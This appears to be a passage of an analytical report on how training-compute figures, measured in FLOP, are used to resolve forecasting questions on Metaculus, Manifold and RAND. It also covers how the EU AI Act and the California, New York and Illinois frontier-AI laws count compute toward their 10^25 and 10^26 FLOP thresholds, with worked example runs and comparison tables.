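A more specific check will be possible at the end of 2026. If progress matches the speed of *AI 2027*, the group's older model implies an 80% time horizon of about three workweeks by then. A trajectory the group built by hand in its new model implies about a year, roughly 17 times as long if both use the same reliability standard. A measured horizon of three workweeks would therefore be on schedule under the older model but far behind under the new one.

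## Forecasting questions that ask for a FLOP figure

The AI Futures Project could use a rough range to grade its own scenario where a figure was missing. Forecasting platforms have less freedom to do this because they have to resolve each question by criteria written in advance. Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them, Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts on policy questions. All three have run questions about training compute.

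Questions that ask for a FLOP figure used to be easier to settle. In January 2019 Metaculus opened *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), a question about whether a training run would use roughly 6 × 10^23 operations by the end of that year. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70% chance, and Metaculus resolved it No a month after the deadline. Frontier developers have since published fewer details of their training, and most questions about their recent models are still open.

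### Whether fine-tuning has overtaken pretraining

Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* is a market on whether, before 2026, a developer would use more FLOP to fine-tune a frontier language model than to pretrain it. Fine-tuning here includes all RL, as well as training on synthetic (model-generated) data.

When the deadline passed, the market's creator couldn't tell whether this had happened, so they reopened the market on January 9, 2026 until the end of the year. If the answer is still unclear then, the market will resolve N/A, which cancels the trades. The creator offered to resolve it sooner if anyone provided FLOP figures for a 2025 training run. One commenter suggested Grok 4, whose launch chart showed equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, but called this weak evidence.

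The event had seemed unlikely not long before. In a September 2024 copy of the market, a Manifold trader estimated that Meta had used about 100 billion tokens to post-train Llama 3.1. Meta had pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so by that estimate post-training used less than 1% as many.

Traders priced a Yes at 42% in December 2025 and 37% the following March. These prices are hard to interpret, partly because an N/A returns everyone's stake, so they reflect only how likely a Yes is if the market resolves Yes or No. A Yes also needs just one documented run, whereas a strict No would need figures from every frontier developer. People betting on No are therefore partly betting that the creator will accept incomplete evidence.

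Even a full set of FLOP figures might not be enough to resolve the market, because the model must also have "frontier" performance. The market defines this by perplexity on the Pile, a public collection of text, or on something similar. Lower perplexity is better, so "above" the previous year's best presumably means a lower perplexity. Outsiders usually can't measure perplexity for closed models, and like the loss in the Direct Approach, it is a poor test of a reasoning model.

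### A model without a figure

The creator of Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model* has settled which model the question refers to, but not the FLOP figure. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards a model needs according to how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 the creator chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model to qualify, writing that Anthropic's documents were confusing on this point but that Opus 4.5 qualified much more clearly than earlier models.

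The market will resolve after the first credible report of that model's training compute. None had appeared by February 2026, when the six traders put the probability at 30% for 10^27 FLOP, 26% for 3 × 10^26 and 16% for figures not listed. Manifold gives the closing year as 9999, so the market can stay open indefinitely.

The available answers are about half an order of magnitude apart, which is finer than the precision of most outside estimates. If Epoch AI estimated Opus 4.5's training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and labeled the estimate speculative, its 90% interval would run from about 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. That interval would cover seven possible answers, but the market would still resolve to the middle one, 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

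If traders disagree about how to count, the question's creator will follow the method in Epoch AI's most recent report at the time of resolution. This is a sensible way to avoid an argument, but it means the counting rule could change before the question resolves. If Epoch AI decides in 2028 to include the compute used to generate synthetic data, the answer for a model released in 2025 could change.

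### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its database, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The *Epoch Database Guide* gave the same definition in the same words in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so Epoch AI did not adopt it in response to reasoning models. The total also includes the compute used to train any pretrained models that the developer used as components.

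RL counts under this definition because it is a distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model, but it is less clear how much of its compute counts. The guide allows a total to come from the developer's own report, from chip-hours, or from "backpropagation gradient updates". Counting gradient updates covers the tokens a model learned from, at 6N FLOP each, but not the 2N FLOP needed to generate each token of its attempts. Chip-hours normally cover both. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because working from hardware means assuming what fraction of peak speed the chips achieved.

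Epoch AI's documentation has no rule for synthetic data or for the teacher models that often produce it. A teacher isn't a component of the finished system, so the rule about components doesn't seem to cover it. In practice, Epoch AI doesn't count generating synthetic data as part of the final run. It estimates that final runs of released models accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Counting all of that compute would therefore multiply OpenAI's total for that year by about ten.

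Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists three revisions to the documentation between June 2024 and July 2025, none concerning RL or synthetic data. The database also rarely separates the stages of training. It gives total training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), but a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260. For most models, it therefore could not be used to settle Manifold's question about fine-tuning.

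Epoch AI was still maintaining the database in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives November 24 as the date of the latest update, and its *AI models* says that major models should generally be added within two weeks of release. But a model can be added without a FLOP figure. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 shows that it was still estimating compute for closed models in 2025, but it is unclear whether it has done so for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra.

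### A 10^27 FLOP model before June 2027

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is the most carefully written of these questions. Forecasters give separate probabilities that a US and a non-US organization will train a model using at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. In December 2025, the consensus on the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was 81% for a US organization and 55% for a non-US one.

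Under the question's text, a developer's own statement takes priority over Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI stops providing estimates and no developer has made a statement, the administrators will consult experts or other research organizations.

The question doesn't define which operations count, so in practice the count follows Epoch AI's rule when Epoch AI supplies the figure and the developer's rule when the developer does. If OpenAI announced a total that included the compute used to generate synthetic data, that total would override a lower one from Epoch AI under the question's order of sources.

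The fallback also leaves a gap. If a developer releases a model without a figure, the administrators will wait for Epoch AI's estimate. The experts have a role only if Epoch AI "is no longer providing estimates". Epoch AI could keep its database running but give no estimate for the one decisive model, and then neither clause would resolve the question.

GPT-6 Astra's training run may have passed 10^27 FLOP, and OpenAI released the model well before the deadline. If Epoch AI published a qualifying estimate in early 2027, the question would resolve as of Astra's publication date. RAND would not score forecasts made after that date, including those from people who raised their probability after seeing Astra's release.

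Another clause voids the question if it emerges that a model published before September 17, 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch AI doubled its estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the question would be void regardless of the size of Astra's run. The clause makes sense, because forecasters shouldn't earn points for an event that had already happened, but it means that better information about an old model could void two years of forecasts.

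The administrators also ignore Epoch AI's confidence labels. If the largest estimate by the deadline were 9 × 10^26 FLOP and labeled "speculative", the question would resolve No, even though there would be about a 48% chance that the true figure was above 10^27. If the estimate were labeled "confident", the chance would still be about 44%. Both percentages treat Epoch AI's interval as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters are therefore predicting the published central estimate more than the actual training compute.

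The two probabilities may not deserve much weight either. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* gave a 73% chance of this happening before 2027. RAND's forecasters had given a 55% chance that a non-US organization would train a model with ten times as much compute by a deadline only five months later. The two groups forecast at different times, and the non-US organization might not be Chinese. Still, someone who accepted both numbers would have to expect the largest training runs outside the United States to grow very fast.

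### One run on both sides of the line

A hypothetical run shows how much the missing rule matters. A developer pretrains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 10^14 tokens. The pretraining set includes 2 × 10^13 synthetic tokens, which the developer selected from 5 × 10^13 generated by a teacher model of the same size. Training the teacher took 4 × 10^26 FLOP. During RL, the new model generates another 10^14 tokens, and the developer trains it on half of them.

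| Operations | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at 6N per token | 6.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
| RL updates, at 6N per token | 3.0 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Generating the attempts for RL, at 2N per token | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Generating synthetic data, at 2N per token | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Training the teacher | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

The total is 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP if only gradient updates are counted and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP if the attempts are included. RAND's question would resolve No with the first total and Yes with the second. Both totals are consistent with Epoch AI's documentation, and the developer could honestly publish either.

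An outsider would probably arrive at a third number. Suppose the developer's Blackwell GPUs reach 40% of their peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in training but only 10% while generating attempts. Pretraining and updates would then take 9 × 10^11 chip-seconds and generation 8 × 10^11, or about 197 days in total on 100,000 GPUs. An outsider who knew the number of GPUs and the dates, and assumed 40% throughout, would calculate 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 55% more than the run used even with the attempts included.

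The same run could also resolve Manifold's fine-tuning market to either Yes or No. RL used a total of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and pretraining used 6.0 × 10^26, so the answer is No if all of the pretraining counts as pretraining. But a fifth of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, and if the developer saved them until after the ordinary text, they count as fine-tuning. That raises fine-tuning by 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 6.2 × 10^26 and lowers pretraining to 4.8 × 10^26, which makes the answer Yes.

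The market counts "training on synthetic data, or additional supervised learning" as fine-tuning, with a condition in parentheses that it come after training on a generic dataset. The condition may apply to both items or only to the second, and the result depends on which reading is correct if the developer mixed the synthetic tokens in from the start. The creator foresaw part of this difficulty and wrote that the market would probably resolve as ambiguous if all leading models came to include RL or instruction training in their first stage.

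### The largest run, year by year

Metaculus has asked about the largest training run in two ways. The older question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), closed to forecasts in March 2025, with its resolution still pending. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP is about 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days.

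The newer version, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), covers successive years and is due to close in 2123. By June 2026, 98 people had forecast on it. The word "estimated" makes the question easier to resolve, because Metaculus can use the best available figure without showing that it is true. The headline value has been 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

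The counting problem hardly affects a related Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, which is about the largest training run before world output starts growing that fast. Such growth is close to what Cotra meant by transformative AI. In June 2026 the question's eight forecasters had a median of 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39. The forecast spans more than ten orders of magnitude, so including the attempts in RL would make little difference, but nearly any outcome would also fit.

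Notation can also make a threshold ambiguous. Another Metaculus question, about stolen models, has a threshold for 2026 written as "10e26". Strictly, that means 10^27, but a forecaster could easily read it as 10^26. Metaculus resolved that part of the question No.

### Why Metaculus annulled a question at 90%

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would officially find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP. The community forecast stood at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, so nobody's forecast counted.

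Metaculus very probably annulled the question for a political reason: the government had dropped the process on which a finding would have rested. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recounts that developers of models with very high training compute had to notify the federal government, and that President Trump rescinded the order at the start of his term. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether the order would be revoked or materially amended. It resolved Yes on the day the first question was annulled, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the rescission led to the annulment.

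xAI released Grok 3 a month later, so the forecasters were probably right that a model above 10^26 FLOP was near, but that wasn't what they had been asked. Had Metaculus kept the question open and resolved it No for lack of a finding, a 90% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for a Yes. An annulment was kinder, though it also means that the question provides no evidence about how well people forecast compute.

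### How many models will pass each threshold

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* projected the number of notable models above a given amount of training compute. A model is notable if it set a benchmark record, has many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or is historically important.

The method first projects the training compute of the largest run by multiplying hardware spending, operations per dollar and run length. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Other runs follow the historical distribution of sizes relative to the largest, and the number of notable models grows 18% a year. Epoch AI then draws models at random from that distribution and counts how many exceed the threshold.

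| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | 10 | |
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Start of 2028 | | 80 | |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so Astra would be roughly on schedule if its training run exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2028 in the median scenario, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one.

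Epoch AI does not appear to have published a comparison of these projections with the actual counts. A comparison would be difficult because the projection is based on models that have compute estimates. In 2023, that was 44 of 70 notable base models, or 63%. If developers' secrecy lowered the share to 40%, the database would show 19 models instead of the projected 30, even if companies trained as many large models as expected. A count of 19 at the start of 2027 could then mean either that the median scenario was right or that growth had been slower.

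Reasoning models complicate the count as well. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs and doesn't count post-trained versions separately, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it as one model. If a company pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and makes five reasoning models from it, each with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, then each reasoning model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Epoch AI would count the five as one model above 10^26 FLOP. Someone counting released models would count five, and someone counting only pretraining compute would count none.

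Epoch AI acknowledged that some post-trained versions might matter in their own right, and that how the growth of inference would affect training was an open question. It relied on the trends having survived earlier changes in AI, and its method had worked fairly well when tested on past data over five years. This is decent support for the growth of the largest runs, but weaker support for the number of distinct runs, because RL gives companies a new reason to keep improving a base model they already have.

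### What a published total would settle

The simplest problem with these questions is that developers may keep their compute figures secret. A single credible figure from Anthropic would settle the ASL-3 market, unless traders disputed how Anthropic had counted. Such doubts can persist after a forecast's deadline. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* still gave a 28% chance that a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP had appeared by the end of 2025.

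Other questions need more than a total:

| Question | Would a developer's published total settle it? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning above pretraining | No. It also needs a breakdown by stage, a reading of the clause on synthetic data and a test of perplexity. |
| First ASL-3 model | Yes, if traders accept the way Anthropic counted. |
| 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 | Yes for the developer's group of countries, if the total is high enough and the model is recent enough. |
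| Largest run in a given year | Only if no rival could have trained a larger model. |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | No. It needs a figure for each plausible candidate. |

The blurred line between pretraining and post-training causes the most trouble for questions about the ratio of compute between them. RAND's question is less affected, because moving a token from one stage to the other doesn't change the total. The total does depend on whether it includes synthetic data, teacher models, and the reward models that score attempts during RL. Epoch AI points out that all of these can use significant compute. Even with full disclosure, two people could disagree about whether the teacher's compute belongs in the total. If the teacher helped train ten models, they would also have to decide whether to count all of its compute toward each model or only a tenth.

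Question writers rely on one estimator partly by choice. A Manifold market on events in 2026 includes the claim that Epoch AI "will estimate" a run above 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is easy to check, but forecasters have to predict what Epoch AI will do as well as what the developer will do. If there is a 60% chance of such a run and a 50% chance that Epoch AI would then publish an estimate above the threshold, the right price is 30%, and a reader who took that as the chance of the run would underestimate it by half.

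Relying on a single person is even riskier. In Metaculus's *Amplified forecasting* question, 23 people tried to predict what a forecaster named Buck would conclude about the largest training run before 2030. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

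## Legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Legislatures can require developers to calculate their training compute, while forecasting platforms have to wait for someone to publish a figure. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set one of 10^26. Each threshold implies a forecast that the models above it are the ones that may be dangerous.

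Such a forecast can fail because a model above the threshold is harmless or because a model below it is dangerous. The EU allows for both errors by letting developers contest the classification of a model above the threshold and letting regulators add a model below it. California's law has neither procedure, so its classifications depend more on the threshold.

### How the EU line works

Under the AI Act, companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and offer it on the EU market ("providers") generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

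A model belongs in this stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that they will. Providers allocate their chips before pretraining, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the run begins.

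A provider can rebut the presumption by submitting evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The criteria include parameter count, data set size, training compute and the types of data the model handles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. After six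 months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

A model legally enters the stricter class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute. A developer that reached the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, would therefore have the stricter duties without having to tell the Commission, which would have to discover the model itself.

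The Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks by a delegated act, a measure that adjusts parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the 10^25 threshold as in force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to July 18, 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the Commission published its guidelines on July 18, 2025.

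### What the Commission counts

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, say that cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission adds a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to updating its parameters.

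The guidelines' annex on compute doesn't mention RL by name, but RL updates the parameters, so its compute counts. The compute used to generate attempts during RL almost certainly counts too, because the model learns from them. Under the closest explicit rule, which covers synthetic data that isn't public, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, the compute for failed attempts in an RL run also counts.

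The Commission counts compute used to generate samples that are later rejected. It excludes compute that improves the model only through what researchers learn from it, such as failed experiments and exploratory runs that lead to a better training method. It also excludes compute used for evaluations, for generating publicly available synthetic data, and for training teacher models and reward models. Running reward models to score attempts probably counts, since the exclusion covers only their training.

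These rules settle most of what the forecasting questions left open. The hypothetical run in the previous section totaled 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP without the attempts in RL and 1.1 × 10^27 with them. Under the guidelines, the total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, because the compute used to generate the attempts and the private synthetic data counts, but the compute used to train the teacher does not.

The exclusion for teachers can hide a great deal of compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters, using 10^26 FLOP, and never sells it. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens, and the company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on those and 18 trillion others:

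- generating the synthetic data: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- training the smaller model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model's total compute for legal purposes is 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the EU threshold of 10^25, though the model depends on a training run ten times larger than the threshold.

Providers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30%. This is much more precise than outside estimates, whose intervals extend at least a factor of 3 in either direction. The Commission suggests working from chip usage or from the model's architecture, and for some dense models it gives the formula 6 × total parameters × tokens. This formula would greatly overstate pretraining compute for mixture-of-experts models, by a factor of about 23 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters but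 uses only 5.1 billion per token.

### The one-third rule

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts a model trained by others normally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission expects this high threshold to exempt most fine-tuning. If the original is in the stricter class, the new model is too. Otherwise, the new provider only has to document its changes and the new training data.

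The one-third rule is another forecast about compute. The European Commission wants to cover modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or risk, and it expects a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute to do this. RL can do it with much less. RL greatly improved the performance of DeepSeek's R1-Zero in mathematics, and Epoch AI estimates that RL for R1 took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If another company had done that RL on DeepSeek's base model, the modification would have fallen below the threshold. Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it built on another company's model, fell much further below.

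The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification made a company the provider. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold, a third of that compute, with a third of 10^25 FLOP for originals in the stricter class and a third of 10^23 for others. By Epoch AI's figures, pretraining R1 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the usual threshold would be about 10^24. An RL run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is below that but 18 times the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22. A company that did this run would therefore normally become a provider if the original's compute were unknown, but not if it were public.

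A model can also cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone becoming responsible for a model above that threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because it includes the compute used to train the inherited parameters. But the second company added only 22% to the original compute, so it normally isn't a provider, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. If the first company had done the RL itself, that compute would have counted toward its model's total, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run as work on the same model.

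### Three states with one definition

The three state laws define a "frontier model" almost identically, as a foundation model trained by its developer with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, requires the total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The same phrase appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill text for the revised RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

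The definition names RL, so RL compute counts in all three states. The most natural reading of "computing for" RL covers both generating attempts and learning from them. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models, and it is debatable whether generating training data is part of the training run.

Each law also has a revenue test. A company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Illinois will also require large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028.

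The revenue test can reduce a company's duties, but it can't extend the law to a model below the compute threshold. At Epoch AI's price of about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $200 million, so the lighter duties apply mostly to startups that pay for such runs with investors' money. The test measures whether a company can afford to comply and has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

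California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In mid-November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* still showed the April 2026 version of the definitions, with an effective date of January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and that law also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

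### The compute that no line counts

The EU and state rules agree on most of the training run but leave out customers' use of the model:

| Compute | EU, for the 10^25 line | States, for the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| RL updates | count under the general rule | count by name |
| Generating attempts during RL | almost certainly counts | probably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including rejected samples | not mentioned |
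| Training a teacher or reward model | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | don't count | not mentioned |
| Inference by users | doesn't count | doesn't count |

A developer can therefore raise a model's capability after release without changing its legal status. The extra inference compute that raised o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 would not count toward either threshold.

Ansari describes inference as a loophole in the thresholds and suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a single pass may need only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured. At Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for most language tasks, cutting training compute by that much would take 100 to 10,000 times as much inference compute on every task, which would be very expensive in a product with millions of customers.

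Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model and using extra inference. The Commission's guidelines cover much of the first three by counting the compute that went into inherited parameters. Extra inference can affect a model's EU status only through an assessment of its capabilities. For example, the Commission advises providers that contest a classification to describe the model's expected tool use and context length.

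### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1

GPT-5 and R1 are good tests of the two thresholds because each reached high capability with unusually little training compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for every model except GPT-4.5, whose range comes from the earlier chip calculation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line at 10^25 | State line at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.6 × 10^24 | below | below |
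| GPT-5 | about 5 × 10^25 | above | probably below |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7 × 10^26 | above | above |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | above | above |

The 10^25 FLOP threshold works well for GPT-5, which was clearly among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in August 2025, the month the EU duties began to apply. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is five times the threshold, so GPT-5 would exceed it even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 3.

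The 10^26 FLOP threshold is worse at separating stronger models from weaker ones, because GPT-4.5 is above it and GPT-5, the stronger model, is probably below. If the 90% interval for GPT-5's training compute extended a factor of 3 either side of the estimate, there would be about a 15% chance that GPT-5 was also above the threshold.

The state laws don't mention synthetic data, which could also matter. Suppose GPT-5's pretraining and RL used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of the illustrative range given earlier, and OpenAI used a teacher model with a trillion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens for it. Generating those tokens would take another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would then be a frontier model only if this compute counted, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

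California had not yet enacted SB 53 when GPT-5 came out, so the test shows how the definition would have worked. OpenAI would still have been a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. But the law attaches most duties to frontier models, including publishing a transparency report, summarizing risk assessments and reporting incidents. If GPT-5 was below the threshold, OpenAI would have had these duties for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, its flagship. Further RL could bring a model like GPT-5 over the threshold, because compute used after the original training run counts toward the total.

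R1 is below both thresholds. DeepSeek would have had to use another 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP to cross the EU threshold, more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for RL, so the counting rule hardly matters for R1.

R1's training compute is well above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to indicate a general-purpose model, so R1 would be in the Act's basic class. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some basic duties, including technical documentation, unless the model is in the stricter class. This exemption could apply to R1, whose weights DeepSeek made public. For an open model, crossing 10^25 FLOP would therefore remove this exemption as well as add new duties.

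R1-Zero's 71% on AIME 2024 was not far below the roughly 80% at the top of OpenAI's o1 chart, which is strong evidence that advanced mathematical reasoning doesn't require 10^25 FLOP. The score doesn't show that R1 was dangerous, since a model can do well in mathematics without being able to help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It is therefore undecided whether R1 counts against the threshold as a forecast of danger. GPT-5 is probably a counterexample to the narrower claim that the most capable models are above the threshold if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, but not if it is 10^25.

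### The case for a first filter

Supporters of the thresholds can reply that nobody should expect a FLOP figure to identify dangerous models precisely. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but considers a compute threshold currently the most suitable way to decide which models count as general-purpose. It values a single number that reflects both model size and the amount of data and that providers can estimate fairly easily. Ansari criticizes reliance on training compute but still considers the thresholds a useful pre-screen.

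The strongest practical argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before there is a model to test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, so its duties can begin before release, when there is still time to evaluate the model and secure its weights. RL weakens this advantage a little, because a developer can extend an RL run if the results are good. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold once RL added 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission deals with this by requiring providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life, and the developer still controls how much RL it does.

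A filter can also tolerate errors if a later stage corrects them. In the EU, the provider of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and follow the stricter duties for a period, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. This makes R1 a much less serious objection to the EU system than to the number 10^25. But the Commission has to notice such models first, and developers below the threshold don't have to notify it.

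The defense is weaker for the states. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass more laws. Until it does, the state can only encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. But the law mainly requires disclosure, and the legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Failing to cover a model therefore matters less than it would under a law that restricted what developers could release.

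A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, and whether it becomes too low or too high depends on which models the law is meant to cover. The EU's stricter class is meant to cover the "most advanced" models, which the Commission interprets as a standard that rises with the frontier, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold is becoming too low. Grok 4 took about 50 times that much compute in 2025, so a model just above the threshold may now be well behind the best, and its provider would have a reasonable case for rebuttal.

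California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, then by September 2026 developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model from a year earlier with about 1.7–3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A model below the 10^26 threshold could then pose the same dangers as the earlier model, so the threshold is becoming too high by California's definition of risk.

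SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department has to keep the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development, which favors a higher threshold even if the absolute risk calls for a lower one. It must also aim for definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first aim well but is hard to verify, because outsiders can only estimate whether a model such as GPT-5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, even though OpenAI knows.

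## Proposals for restating thresholds and forecasts

Laws that set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP don't count the compute customers use to run a model. In February 2025, Ord argued that this could defeat the laws' purpose, because a developer could keep a model below the threshold and make up the difference with inference. Researchers have since proposed lower thresholds, additional thresholds, a combined index, and rules that don't rely on compute. Forecasters also need a measurable quantity that predicts what a model can do.

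### Ord's argument and the evidence against it

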